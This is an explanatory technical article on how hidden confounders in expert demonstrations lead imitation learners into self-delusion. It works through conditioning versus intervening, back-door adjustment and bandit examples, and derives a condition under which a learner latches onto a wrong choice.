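# Hidden confounders in expert demonstrations and how they mislead imitation learning

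## Copying an expert who knows something the record leaves out

In imitation learning, a system learns a skill from recordings of an expert. The recordings usually contain sensor data and the expert's actions, but seldom everything the expert knew. For example, a driver may have heard the weather forecast that morning, and her driving then reflects the forecast even though no sensor recorded it. A model trained on such recordings can learn to infer the forecast from her earlier actions, which helps it predict what she will do next. When the model takes over the controls, this inference misleads it, because it treats its own actions as evidence about the forecast, as though an informed expert had chosen them.

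### Demonstrations and behavioural cloning

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of an expert's observations and actions. The learner uses a collection of demonstrations to produce a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action given what the learner has seen so far. The standard method is behavioural cloning, which treats this as ordinary supervised prediction. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) describe the simplest version, which splits the demonstrations into pairs of an observation o and the action a that followed it, then chooses the policy π that makes the recorded actions most probable.

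```
chosen π  =  the π that maximises  Σ log π(a | o),  summed over all recorded pairs
```

Behavioural cloning trains a model by maximum-likelihood estimation. With enough data and a flexible enough model, it learns how often the expert actually takes each action in each recorded situation. The formula includes neither a reward nor a statement of what the task is for. The method is widely used in robotics, including in the large general-purpose models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements.

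A policy that sees only the current observation performs poorly whenever the right action depends on something out of view. *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of searching a cluttered scene for an object and adding an exact number of ingredients, where a robot has to remember what it has already done. It also notes that the most successful robot policies still lack memory. If only the expert knew the missing fact, a policy without memory can at best reproduce the expert's average behaviour, so it acts at random in the situations where the expert relied on that fact.

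Giving the learner the whole history of the episode can help it infer what the record leaves out. *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) describes a self-driving car whose sensors miss a stop sign. If the cars around it slow down for a few moments, a policy that sees the past can work out that it should slow down too. Such a policy is a sequence model, which, like a language model, predicts the next item in a sequence from all the items before it. But the history also includes the learner's own past actions, and these mislead it.

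### The icy road

In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) imagine training a self-driving car on data from human drivers. The drivers know the weather forecast, which the car doesn't have, and slow down in icy conditions even where the ice is invisible. Speed in the recordings is therefore good evidence about ice, and a model predicting the driver's next move ought to use it. But once the car drives itself, the model applies the same inference to the car's own speed, and infers from driving fast that there is no ice.

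An example with invented numbers shows how this builds up. Half of all trips are icy, and on each stretch of road a driver goes fast with probability 0.9 if the road is dry and 0.1 if it is icy. The road itself gives no sign of which it is. If a driver takes the first stretch fast, the probability that the road is dry is 0.9, and the probability that the driver also takes the second stretch fast is 0.82. When the model drives, it has no information about the ice, so it picks fast or slow for the first stretch at even odds. If it picks fast, its estimate that the road is dry rises to 0.9, and it goes fast again with probability 0.82. After two fast stretches, the estimate is about 0.99, and the model goes fast a third time with probability 0.89. The estimate rises only because of the model's own choices, the first of which was random, and not because of any information about the road.

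The ice is a confounder, which Swamy defines as an unobserved variable that influences a relationship one would like to model. In imitation learning, a hidden confounder is an unrecorded variable that influences both the expert's actions and what follows them. Ice makes the driver slow down and also makes a skid more likely. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) separates confounders the expert can observe, which amount to privileged information, from those the expert cannot observe, which add noise to the demonstrations. The forecast is privileged information, while wind that pushes a pilot's aircraft off course is noise and requires different corrections.

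### Conditioning and intervening

The mistake in the icy-road example is confusing seeing with doing. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) illustrates the difference with a garden sprinkler. Someone who finds the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who has just turned it on can infer neither from the fact that it is running.

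Conditioning on a variable means updating beliefs after observing it, so its value also counts as evidence about its causes. Intervening, written do(a), means setting the action from outside, so the action still has its effects but is no longer evidence about its usual causes. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, place the two on different levels of a hierarchy of causal questions. Whether a car will avoid an accident if it brakes hard is a question about intervening, and in general no amount of passive observation can answer it without further assumptions.

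A graph with nodes for the hidden variable, the action and the outcome is enough to show the difference. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

```
The expert sets the speed:    ice → speed     ice → skid     speed → skid
The learner sets the speed:                   ice → skid     speed → skid
```

An intervention removes the arrow that points into the action. Everything else stays the same, as Aalen, Røysland and colleagues (2012) explain in *Causality, mediation and time*. Ice still makes the road slippery and speed still makes a skid more likely, but the learner's speed no longer depends on the ice, so nobody can infer from the speed whether the road is icy.

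In symbols, let θ (theta) stand for the hidden variable, a for the action and o for the outcome. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, put the two resulting beliefs side by side, where the sign ∝ means "proportional to":

```
Conditioning:   P(θ | a, o)      ∝   P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
Intervening:    P(θ | do(a), o)  ∝   P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)
```

The only change is to drop the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken this action if θ were true. With the invented numbers above, the chance of a dry road then stays at 0.5 however fast the car has been going. The factor for the outcome remains, so the learner can still learn from what happens. If the car goes fast and its wheels slip, the slip is evidence of ice because it depends on the condition of the road.

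Which arrow to remove depends on a causal account that a table of recorded frequencies does not contain. Ortega and colleagues point out that if the action came first and caused the hidden fact, setting the action really would determine that fact. Aalen and colleagues cite the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's long-standing objection to removing arrows at all. She argues that real policies are never introduced so cleanly and usually disturb other variables. This is a serious worry in medicine or economics, but it has less force here because the designer of a learned policy knows what goes into each action, namely the recorded history and perhaps a random number.

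### Two distributions over trajectories

The same point carries over to a whole episode. Write τ (tau) for a trajectory, the full sequence of states s and actions a. Vuorio and colleagues assume that θ stays fixed for the length of an episode, as ice would over a short drive, and they write down how probable each trajectory is when the expert acts and when the learner acts:

```
Expert:    P(τ | θ) = P(s₀ | θ) × ∏ₜ [ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, θ) × π_expert(aₜ | sₜ, θ) ]

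Learner:   P(τ | θ) = P(s₀ | θ) × ∏ₜ [ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, θ) × π_learner(aₜ | s₀, a₀, …, sₜ) ]
```

The first factor is the probability of the starting state. Inside the brackets, P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, θ) describes how the world responds to an action and is the same in both lines. The last term differs because the expert's action depends on the current state and θ, while the learner's depends on the history and not on θ itself. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes this central difference in causal terms, as one between the observational distribution that demonstrations follow and the interventional distribution that an imitator produces by running its own policy.

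Behavioural cloning trains only on the expert's demonstrations. With the history as input and perfect training, it learns what Vuorio and colleagues call the conditional policy. This policy forms a belief about θ from the whole history, including past actions, and mixes the expert's possible behaviours in proportion to that belief. The interventional policy mixes them in the same way but bases its belief only on how the world responded to the actions. The conditional policy predicts recorded expert behaviour better because the expert's actions carry information about θ. A developer who compares models by their accuracy on held-out demonstrations will therefore prefer the conditional policy, even though it goes wrong when it acts.

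The size of the imitator's error depends on where the evidence about θ comes from. If the environment's responses reveal θ quickly, the two policies soon agree. Vuorio and colleagues expect large errors when the expert acts deterministically in a noisy environment, or when θ affects the expert's behaviour everywhere but the environment only in places. The icy road is an example of the second case, because a careful driver slows down for the whole trip but the ice may affect the car only in a bend or under braking.

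The interventional policy may need many steps before it performs well, and it is not guaranteed to explore in the way that identifies θ fastest. It is also hard to obtain, because computing it directly requires knowing how the expert behaves under each value of θ, and θ is missing from the record. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning it from recordings alone as an open problem. Vuorio and colleagues have since proved that this is possible, but only under strong assumptions, such as infinitely long demonstrations that keep returning to every combination of state and action.

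### Ordinary compounding error

Imitation learners also fail because of covariate shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the learner meets when it acts. This problem is older and better known, and it doesn't involve hidden information. A small mistake puts the learner in a situation the expert never got into. The demonstrations give no guidance there, so the learner makes further mistakes.

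Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic result that a policy that errs with probability ε in the expert's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition for the square. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and a learner that never recovers loses every step from then on. With an error rate of one in a thousand and an episode of 100 steps, it loses about 4.9 steps on average, compared with an expected 0.1 mistakes if it had stayed in the expert's situations. Errors can compound far faster in physical control. Lazzati and colleagues prove that in some smooth, deterministic environments, the learner's shortfall grows in proportion to 2^T, even when the expert reacts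 only to a fully visible current state.

Nothing is hidden in any of these examples, and the damage shrinks to zero as ε does. A hidden confounder causes a bias that does not shrink to zero with ε, so even a perfect predictor of the expert has it. Ortega and colleagues stress that neither a more expressive model nor more data would remove this bias, even if the dataset contained every possible sequence of interactions.

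Swamy instead treats hidden context as an especially severe source of covariate shift. Early in an episode no learner has gathered enough information to act well, so some initial mistakes are unavoidable, and the learner's history soon stops resembling an expert's. Both descriptions fit the icy road, but they differ on whether more data would help. If unfamiliar histories were the whole problem, a large enough set of demonstrations would fix it, and Ortega and colleagues argue that it would not. In practice the two failures are hard to distinguish. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that the errors of behavioural cloning grew strongly with the length of the task, and it suggests that the deeper source may be misspecification, meaning that no policy open to the learner matches the expert's, more than a shortage of samples. An expert who knows more than the learner can produce that mismatch.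 DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced, is a remedy for both failures. The learner acts, and the expert labels each situation with the action the expert would have taken.

### Where the idea came from, and its names

The idea grew out of control theory. In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, Ortega and Braun (2008) wanted to combine controllers, each designed for a specific environment, into a single controller for an unknown environment. For a passive observer, the solution is a standard Bayesian mixture, which shifts weight towards whichever candidate best explains the data. But a controller that uses the same mixture to act will also shift weight in response to its own outputs.

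*A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) argues that "it does not make any sense to use one's own actions to do inference". It gives the example of a statistician who fits a model to a series of measurements and then draws a simulated value from it. She would never add that value to her data, since it only reflects what her model already held. If the source of the measurements responds to her simulated value, however, she can no longer ignore it, because the next reading depends on it. The correct update keeps the simulated value as an input to the next reading but drops the probability of the value itself, which is what an intervention does. A controller built on this principle changes its weights only when the environment responds.

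In 2021 Ortega, by then at DeepMind, and his co-authors applied the argument to large sequence models trained on recordings of experts, including language models. They called the error self-delusion or auto-suggestive delusion, and Vuorio and colleagues call it causal delusion. Swamy's term, the latching effect, describes the visible symptom, in which a policy repeats its own earlier actions, as when a car starts to turn and then keeps going in circles. *Workspace Models* (2026) and much other work on robots with memory use two similar-sounding labels, "copycat behavior" and "causal confusion". These refer to policies that copy the previous action or rely on the wrong cue, which can happen even when the learner sees everything the expert saw.

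## Two boxes, a prize and a frog

Even a game with a single decision can produce the error. Ortega and colleagues imagine two closed boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Someone tells the expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. A recording of the game includes which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert was told.

Let θ be the box that holds the prize, a the box that the player opens and o what the player finds there. Three rules describe the whole game:

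```
P(θ = 1) = P(θ = 2) = 1/2
P(a | θ)        = 1 if a = θ, otherwise 0     (the expert opens the right box)
P(prize | θ, a) = 1 if a = θ, otherwise 0     (the other box holds the frog)
```

Multiplying these probabilities gives the expert's column in the table below. In the last column the player has no tip and picks a box at random.

| Prize is in | Player opens | Player finds | Probability, expert plays | Probability, player guesses |
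|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | Box 1 | Prize | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Box 1 | Box 2 | Frog | 0 | 1/4 |
| Box 2 | Box 1 | Frog | 0 | 1/4 |
| Box 2 | Box 2 | Prize | 1/2 | 1/4 |

### A correct prediction about the expert

A model trained on the recordings can't tell in advance which box the expert will open, so it gives each a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model can work out the rest:

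```
P(θ = 1 | a = 1)  =  (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0)  =  1
P(prize | a = 1)  =  1 × 1 + 0 × 0                    =  1
```

The prediction is right, because the expert never opens the wrong box. The same sum for box 2 also gives 1.

When the model plays, it has no tip, so it follows its prediction of the expert and picks a box at even odds. Nobody without the tip could do better. But the model then mistakenly treats its pick as the expert's and predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it picked, although the real chance is 1/2.

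The false certainty does no harm in a game this short, because the player has no later moves for it to affect. It would matter if the player could pay a small fee to look inside first. A system relying on this forecast would never pay, because it predicts a prize whether or not it looks. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the same structure in a stock market. An expert with private information buys before the price rises and sells before it falls, so every recorded trade makes a profit. A model trained on those trades buys or sells at random and forecasts a profit each time, but half of its trades lose money.

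### Back-door adjustment

The correct forecast follows from removing the arrow between the location and the choice. In the diagram of the game, the location θ influences both the choice and the contents, so the choice and the contents are linked in two ways. One link is the direct effect of opening a particular box. The other runs backwards from the choice to θ and then forwards to the contents. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, define a back-door path as one that starts with an arrow pointing into the action. To find the effect of the action alone, one looks for variables that block every such path and that the action does not itself influence. One then averages over their values, using the probabilities they had before the action. Here θ qualifies, and for box 1 the two calculations are:

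```
Conditioning:   P(prize | a)      =  Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ | a)   =  1 × 1   + 0 × 0    =  1
Intervening:    P(prize | do(a))  =  Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ)       =  1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2  =  1/2
```

Conditioning and intervening differ only in the weights they give the two locations. Conditioning weights each location by its probability given that the expert made the choice, while intervening leaves the two at even odds.

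The gap can also reverse a ranking. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a made-up disease that some patients naturally resist. Doctors prescribe a drug mostly to patients with a symptom that only resistant patients have. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if nobody did. The treated patients survive more often because most of them are resistant, but a reader who sees only treatments and outcomes would credit the drug.

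If the player can see where the prize is, for instance through glass boxes, the choice of box adds no information about the prize's location, so P(prize | θ, a) and P(prize | θ, do(a)) are equal. Copying the expert is then safe, and it means opening the box with the prize.

### The factor that differs

The table below applies the two formulas for the belief about θ, with and without the factor P(a | θ), to a player who has opened box 1 and looked inside. Each entry is a weight, and dividing it by the total for the same finding gives a probability.

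| Finding in box 1 | Prize is in | Conditioning: prior × expert's choice × finding | Intervening: prior × finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | Box 1 | 1/2 × 1 × 1 = 1/2 | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 |
| Prize | Box 2 | 1/2 × 0 × 0 = 0 | 1/2 × 0 = 0 |
| Frog | Box 1 | 1/2 × 1 × 0 = 0 | 1/2 × 0 = 0 |
| Frog | Box 2 | 1/2 × 0 × 1 = 0 | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 |

If the agent opens box 1 and finds the prize, both formulas place the prize in box 1. If it finds a frog, the interventional formula correctly places the prize in box 2, but the conditional formula gives both boxes zero weight, which can't be normalized into probabilities. An expert who always knows the prize's location never finds a frog, so the conditional model does not define what to do next. In practice, a trained network would still produce some answer, but it would not be based on anything in the recordings.

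This gap disappears if the expert picks the wrong box one time in ten. The last conditional weight becomes 1/2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05, and both formulas then put the prize in box 2. But before the box is opened, the conditional model still gives a 90% chance of a prize, when the true chance is 1/2.

### Why more recordings do not help

A million recorded games would only confirm what the model has already learned, that the expert always finds a prize. That success rate is wrong for the model's own choices, and an invented second world shows that no analysis of the same recordings, however clever, can extract the right one.

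Suppose that both boxes always hold a prize. The expert still receives a tip naming one box at random and still opens that box. The recordings look exactly as before, with each box open in half of the games and a prize every time. But a player who picks at random now wins every game:

| | Share of recordings with box 1 open | Share of recordings with a prize | P(prize \| do(a)) |
|---|---|---|---|
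| One prize and one frog | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two prizes | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Any method that takes only the recordings as input must give the same answer in both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one. Shpitser and Pearl use an abstract version of this pair to prove that the effect of an action cannot be computed when a hidden variable influences both the action and its outcome and only those two are recorded. Their proof holds even if the analyst knows the causal diagram, although with other diagrams that knowledge can be enough if the right variables are recorded.

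The result still holds when frogs appear in the recordings. Suppose that in the first world the expert picks the wrong box one time in ten, so frogs turn up in 10% of the games. In the second world, suppose each box holds a prize nine times in ten, regardless of the tip. Every combination of choice and finding now occurs, and equally often in both worlds, but a random pick wins half the time in the first world and 90% of the time in the second.

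The boxes illustrate a general result. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that every causal model has a counterpart that produces the same observations but responds differently to interventions.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, give a lower bound on the resulting error. They take all the causal models that fit the data perfectly and find the two that disagree about the largest share of possible interventions. In the worst case, the expected error of any learner that only observes is at least half that share. More examples reduce this bound only if they include new situations. In the box game, the two worlds always disagree about what is in the box the expert left closed, so any learner will be wrong about it at least half the time in one of them.

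Testing on held-out recordings does not expose the problem either. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained image networks on 60,000 pictures of three-digit numbers in which the ink colour tracked the size of each digit. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels for 26% of the edits. Colour-based labels differed from the shape-based labels equally often.

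Letting someone without the tip choose the box separates the two worlds. If there is a frog, the probability that ten random picks in ten fresh games all find prizes is only 1 in 1,024. An intervention can therefore be evaluated either from a causal model that includes the hidden variable or from new data in which the choice did not depend on that variable.

Even with new data, some assumptions remain. Khanzadeh and colleagues propose a method that keeps a list of candidate models, chooses interventions for which they predict different results, and discards the models that the results contradict. It needed an average of 13.6 edits per picture to certify how a network read the digits. The guarantee holds only if the true model was on the list. When a network bypassed a component that every candidate relied on, some certificates were invalid without warning, and twenty further random interventions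 refuted 69% of these invalid certificates.

### Reversing the arrow

The value of 1/2 also depends on the prize being in place before anyone chooses. Imagine instead a host who waits until the player has picked a box and then secretly puts the prize in it. The choice now causes the location, a case that Ortega and colleagues also work out:

```
Location first:   P(θ) × P(a | θ)  =  1/2 × 1  when a = θ     P(θ = a | do(a))  =  1/2
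Choice first:     P(a) × P(θ | a)  =  1/2 × 1  when a = θ     P(θ = a | do(a))  =  1
```

With the host, a random pick always wins, and the certainty that was a delusion in the original game is justified.

Even a recording that included the location would not reveal which game the expert was playing, because the left-hand sides are equal. In each game, the choice matches the location every time, and each box comes up half the time. An observer could tell the games apart only by knowing when the prize went into the box or by letting someone choose without the tip.

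### Conditioning on a desired outcome

Many recordings come from players of mixed ability. One popular way to get good behaviour from such recordings is to train a model to predict actions from the current state and the final result, then prompt it for the actions that go with a good result. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, a sequence model from 2021 that takes a desired total reward as part of its input. Ortega and colleagues object that choosing the goal is an action, but the model treats it as an observation, which leads to false inferences about the hidden variable.

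For example, suppose someone with no tip opens boxes at random, and we keep only the games that ended with a prize. Each box is opened in half of these games, and the prize is always in the opened box, exactly as in the expert's recordings. Selecting for success has made lucky guesses indistinguishable from informed choices, so a model trained on these games will again predict a prize in whichever box it opens.

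Here the player could only guess. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game with a better option, a safe action that always gives a reward of 1. A second action is a gamble that sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. A third is also a gamble, and the recorded player chose each of the three a third of the time. Of the games that ended with a reward of exactly 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used the first gamble. A model asked for a reward of 1 copies those proportions, so its average reward is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5, or about −0.17. Even with infinite data, it would still gamble a third of the time.

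Paster and colleagues also prove that a model conditioned on an outcome reliably achieves it exactly when knowing the outcome would not improve a prediction of how the environment responds to the player's actions. A payment of 1 fails this test because it means that any gamble the player took succeeded. Their remedy is to group games that show similar behaviour and condition on the group's average reward, so that lucky wins are averaged with the losses that usually go with them. In the gambling game, this method scored the maximum of 1.0, while conditioning on the reward itself scored −0.02.

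In a nearly deterministic environment, luck has little effect on outcomes, so there is little chance of mistaking it for skill. Paster and colleagues note that most standard benchmarks are nearly deterministic, which helps explain why the method looked so strong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that the method finds the best policy only under strong conditions, including near-deterministic dynamics and recordings that cover expert behaviour.

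Conditioning on success can also mislead a model about its own later moves. In a game from Douglas and colleagues, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times in a row. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first move wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Among random players, 1/8 start with a diamond and win, while 1/4 start with a heart and win. A model conditioned on winning therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. If it started with a diamond, it would pick two more and win, but the players in its training data who started with a diamond usually didn't.

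Retraining the model on its own winning games corrects this. The probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, because a diamond now always wins and a heart still wins only half the time. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this step leads to an optimal policy in any finite game of this type, provided the original players tried every possible move some of the time. They also tested it on noughts and crosses against a random opponent, counting a draw as half a win. A model conditioned on victory scored 0.71 when it moved first, and 0.83 after two rounds of retraining.

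## Five slot-machine arms and a model that repeats its first guess

The box game ended before the false belief could affect another choice. When a player chooses repeatedly, the belief formed after one choice guides the next. Ortega and colleagues demonstrate this with a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses which of several slot-machine arms to pull without knowing how often each pays.

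The bandit has five arms. The best arm, which stays the same for the whole episode, pays out with probability 0.75, and each of the others pays out with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it with probability only 0.6, and pulls each of the other four with probability 0.1. The recordings contain the pulls and the payouts, but not the number of the best arm, which is the hidden variable θ.

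### One pull without a payout

At first the model has no information, so it pulls each arm with probability 1/5. Suppose it pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. The two formulas for the belief about θ then give different answers:

```
                Arm 3 is best               Any one other arm is best    Belief in arm 3
Conditioning:   1/5 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03     1/5 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015     0.03 / 0.09 = 1/3
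Intervening:    1/5 × 0.25       = 0.05     1/5 × 0.75       = 0.15      0.05 / 0.65 = 1/13
```

Conditioning on the pull and the missing payout raises the probability that arm 3 is the best arm from 1/5 to 1/3, even though the missing payout is evidence against it. An expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best arm, while a missing payout is only three times as likely if it is not. The correct probability is therefore 1/3 for someone watching the expert, but 1/13 for a model that has just picked the arm at random.

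The model chooses its next pull by averaging the expert's pull probabilities, weighted by its belief about which arm is best. The probability of pulling arm 3 again is 0.6 times its belief in arm 3 plus 0.1 times its combined belief in the other arms. After the first pull fails, this is about 0.27 under conditioning and 0.14 under intervening. It was 0.20 before the first pull, so the failure makes the conditional policy more likely to repeat the pull and the interventional policy less likely. If arm 3 had paid out, both policies would have become more likely to repeat the pull, with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.31 respectively.

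The gap widens with every further failure. Each unrewarded pull of arm 3 doubles its odds against any one other arm under conditioning, and cuts them to a third under intervening:

| Unrewarded pulls of arm 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in arm 3, conditioning | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| Belief in arm 3, intervening | 1/5 | 1/13 | 1/37 | 1/109 | 1/325 |

A model that conditions on its own actions would come to treat an arm that never paid anything as the best one, as long as it kept pulling that arm.

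### Twenty rounds under each rule

Ortega and colleagues ran the model three times under each rule, for twenty rounds each time, and published the pulls. Arm 1 was the best in every run.

| Rule | Arms pulled, in order | Pulls of arm 1 in the last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 34333 33333 33333 33333 | 0 |
| Conditioning | 21212 11111 11111 11111 | 10 |
| Conditioning | 55222 25241 22222 22225 | 0 |
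| Intervening | 14431 11531 11411 11111 | 9 |
| Intervening | 54534 53323 11155 11111 | 8 |
| Intervening | 21115 45414 51111 14111 | 8 |

Under conditioning, the model soon settled on one arm, and in two of the three runs it was the wrong one. Under intervening, it tried several arms and ended up mostly on arm 1 each time. Three runs per rule are only an illustration. In the first conditioning run, arm 3 paid out on 5 of its 19 pulls, about the rate expected of a wrong arm. From this record, the conditioning formula gives odds of about six billion to one that arm 3 is the best, while the intervening formula gives it a chance of about 1 in 66,000. The payouts were ample evidence against arm 3, but conditioning also counted the model's own 19 pulls as evidence for it, and these outweighed the payouts.

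A model that settles on a wrong arm does worse than a player who pulls arms at random. The model averages 0.30 payouts per pull, compared with 0.35 for the random player and 0.55 for the expert, because it pulls the best arm only when it copies one of the expert's rare mistakes.

### Thompson sampling

The interventional policy closely resembles Thompson sampling, a 1933 method for bandit problems. The player draws one hypothesis at random from its current belief, acts as if that hypothesis were true, updates the belief on the result, and repeats. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) describes the two-armed case, in which the player draws a pair of average rewards from its belief, pulls the arm with the higher one, and updates on the reward it receives. The player needs no separate instruction to explore, because it pulls each arm with the probability it assigns to that arm being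 the best. It therefore keeps trying uncertain arms and gradually drops those that yield low rewards.

The interventional policy works in the same way. One can sample from its mixture of expert behaviours by drawing a value of θ from the belief and then drawing an action from the expert's policy for that value. After the unrewarded pull of arm 3, the model draws θ = 3 with probability 1/13 and then pulls arm 3 with probability 0.6. Otherwise it draws another value of θ and pulls arm 3 with probability 0.1. Overall, it pulls arm 3 with probability 0.14, as before. Ortega and colleagues therefore present Thompson sampling, which others had treated as a useful rule of thumb, as a consequence of imitating an informed expert correctly.

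The imitator differs from the textbook method only in how it acts on the drawn hypothesis. The textbook method takes the best action under that hypothesis, while the imitator takes the expert's action, mistakes included. Even when the imitator is certain which arm is best, it pulls that arm only 60% of the time, so it can match the expert's performance but not exceed it.

The conditional policy can use the same two steps, drawing a value of θ and copying the matching expert, so random sampling alone does not protect a model from delusion. The belief it samples from must not be updated on the model's own choices. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, meets this requirement automatically. Ortega and colleagues point out that its models treat actions as inputs set from outside and assign them no probability, so the actions can't count as evidence.

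### Abrupt changes in performance

How often a learner gets stuck depends on how reliable the expert and the payouts are. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues varied both in a slightly different version of the bandit in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022). After each pull, the learner receives a plus if the arm was right and a minus if it was wrong, but the signal is flipped with probability f. The expert pulls the right arm with probability 1 − e, and otherwise one of the wrong arms at random. The learner computes its belief exactly, using one of the two formulas, and mixes the expert's behaviours according to that belief.

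Swamy and colleagues tested a grid of values of e and f with five arms, checking whether the learner was still making more mistakes than the expert after 2,000 steps, averaged over 100 trials. The interventional learner matched the expert everywhere except at f = 0.5, where the signal is pure noise and no method could work. The conditional learner matched the expert in some regions of the grid and failed in others, with a sharp boundary between them. The researchers call this a phase transition because a small change in either parameter could turn a learner that eventually matched the expert into one that never did.

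The paper shows one failure in detail, with e = 0.2 and f = 0.3. The interventional learner's probability of pulling the right arm climbed to the expert's 0.8. The conditional learner's stayed at about 0.2, the same as guessing, for all 2,000 steps. It kept pulling whichever arm it had pulled first, despite hundreds of signals that it was wrong. About one learner in five starts on the right arm and then matches the expert's success rate of 0.8. The rest pull the right arm only when they copy one of the expert's mistakes, which happens with probability 0.05. The average is 1/5 × 0.8 + 4/5 × 0.05 = 0.2.

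### A condition for latching

Swamy and colleagues found the outcome so sensitive to the parameters that they considered it hard to predict, but in this small problem a short calculation is enough to predict it. The derivation below starts from their set-up but is not in their paper.

Let K be the number of arms and w a wrong arm that the learner keeps pulling. The log-odds of w is the logarithm of the ratio of the learner's belief in w to its belief in the right arm. Under conditioning, each pull of w changes the log-odds in two ways.

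The first change comes from the action. An expert pulls w with probability 1 − e if w is the right arm and with probability e/(K − 1) if another arm is, so the pull adds the logarithm of that ratio. The second comes from the signal. A plus adds log[(1 − f)/f] and a minus subtracts the same amount. Because w is in fact wrong, a minus arrives with probability 1 − f and a plus with probability f, which makes the average change negative whenever the signal carries any information. Together:

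```
Average change in the log-odds of w, per pull of w

   =   log[ (1 − e)(K − 1) / e ]   −   (1 − 2f) × log[ (1 − f) / f ]
            from the action                  from the signal
```

If the total is positive, repeating a mistake makes the learner more confident in it. For K = 5, e = 0.2 and f = 0.3, the action adds log 16, or about 2.77, to the log-odds of w, and the signal subtracts about 0.34 on average. The total is about +2.4, so each wrong pull multiplies the odds of w by about 11 on average. The odds rise even when the signal is a minus, because the pull multiplies them by 16 and the minus divides them by only 7/3. Under intervening, the action term disappears and each wrong pull lowers the log-odds by 0.34 on average.

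One refinement matters when the expert is unreliable. A learner convinced of w still copies the expert's slips, so it pulls w with probability 1 − e and the right arm with probability e/(K − 1). Each pull of the right arm counts against w twice, once through the action and once through the signal. Pulls of the remaining arms don't affect the comparison. If A is the action term above and D the amount that the signal takes away, the average change per step is:

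```
A × [ (1 − e) − e/(K − 1) ]   −   D × [ (1 − e) + e/(K − 1) ]
```

With e = 0.2 and f = 0.3 this is about +1.8, so the learner stays latched. Ortega and colleagues' bandit, where e is 0.4 and f is 0.25, gives about +0.5. Setting the expression to zero gives the noise level at which a five-armed learner can begin to latch permanently onto a wrong arm:

| Expert's error rate e | Latching possible when the noise f exceeds about |
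|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 |

This explains why the transition is sharp. Over thousands of steps, the average change outweighs the luck of individual signals, so the long-run result depends mainly on whether that average is above or below zero. No wrong belief can last if it is negative. If it is positive, a learner can stay on a wrong arm, though a lucky start can lead it to the right one, where it also stays.

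Swamy and colleagues noticed that the conditional learner coped with a wider range of noise as the expert's error rate went up, which agrees with the table. They attribute this to the recordings, which look more like a random player's when the expert errs often and so make the learner's own histories less unusual by comparison. In terms of the log-odds, the choices of an expert who errs often are weaker evidence, so a learner that mistakes its own choices for the expert's is misled less. Improving the expert can therefore make the imitator worse. Adding arms can too, because the expert then picks any particular wrong arm less often. At an error rate of 0.2, going from 5 arms to 101 raises the action term from 2.8 to 6.0.

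If the expert never errs, the action term is infinite, and a single pull permanently fixes the model's choice, as in the two-box example.

### Evidence from actions and evidence from outcomes

The condition quantifies the rule that the error is large when the expert's actions reveal more about the hidden variable than the outcomes do. Vuorio and colleagues tested this on Ortega and colleagues' bandit by varying the expert's chance of pulling the best arm from 1 down to 1/5, where the expert is no better than random, and the best arm's chance of paying out from 1 down to 1/2. The interventional policy performed about as well as the expert throughout, but the conditional policy did so only where the expert's behaviour was more random than the payouts.

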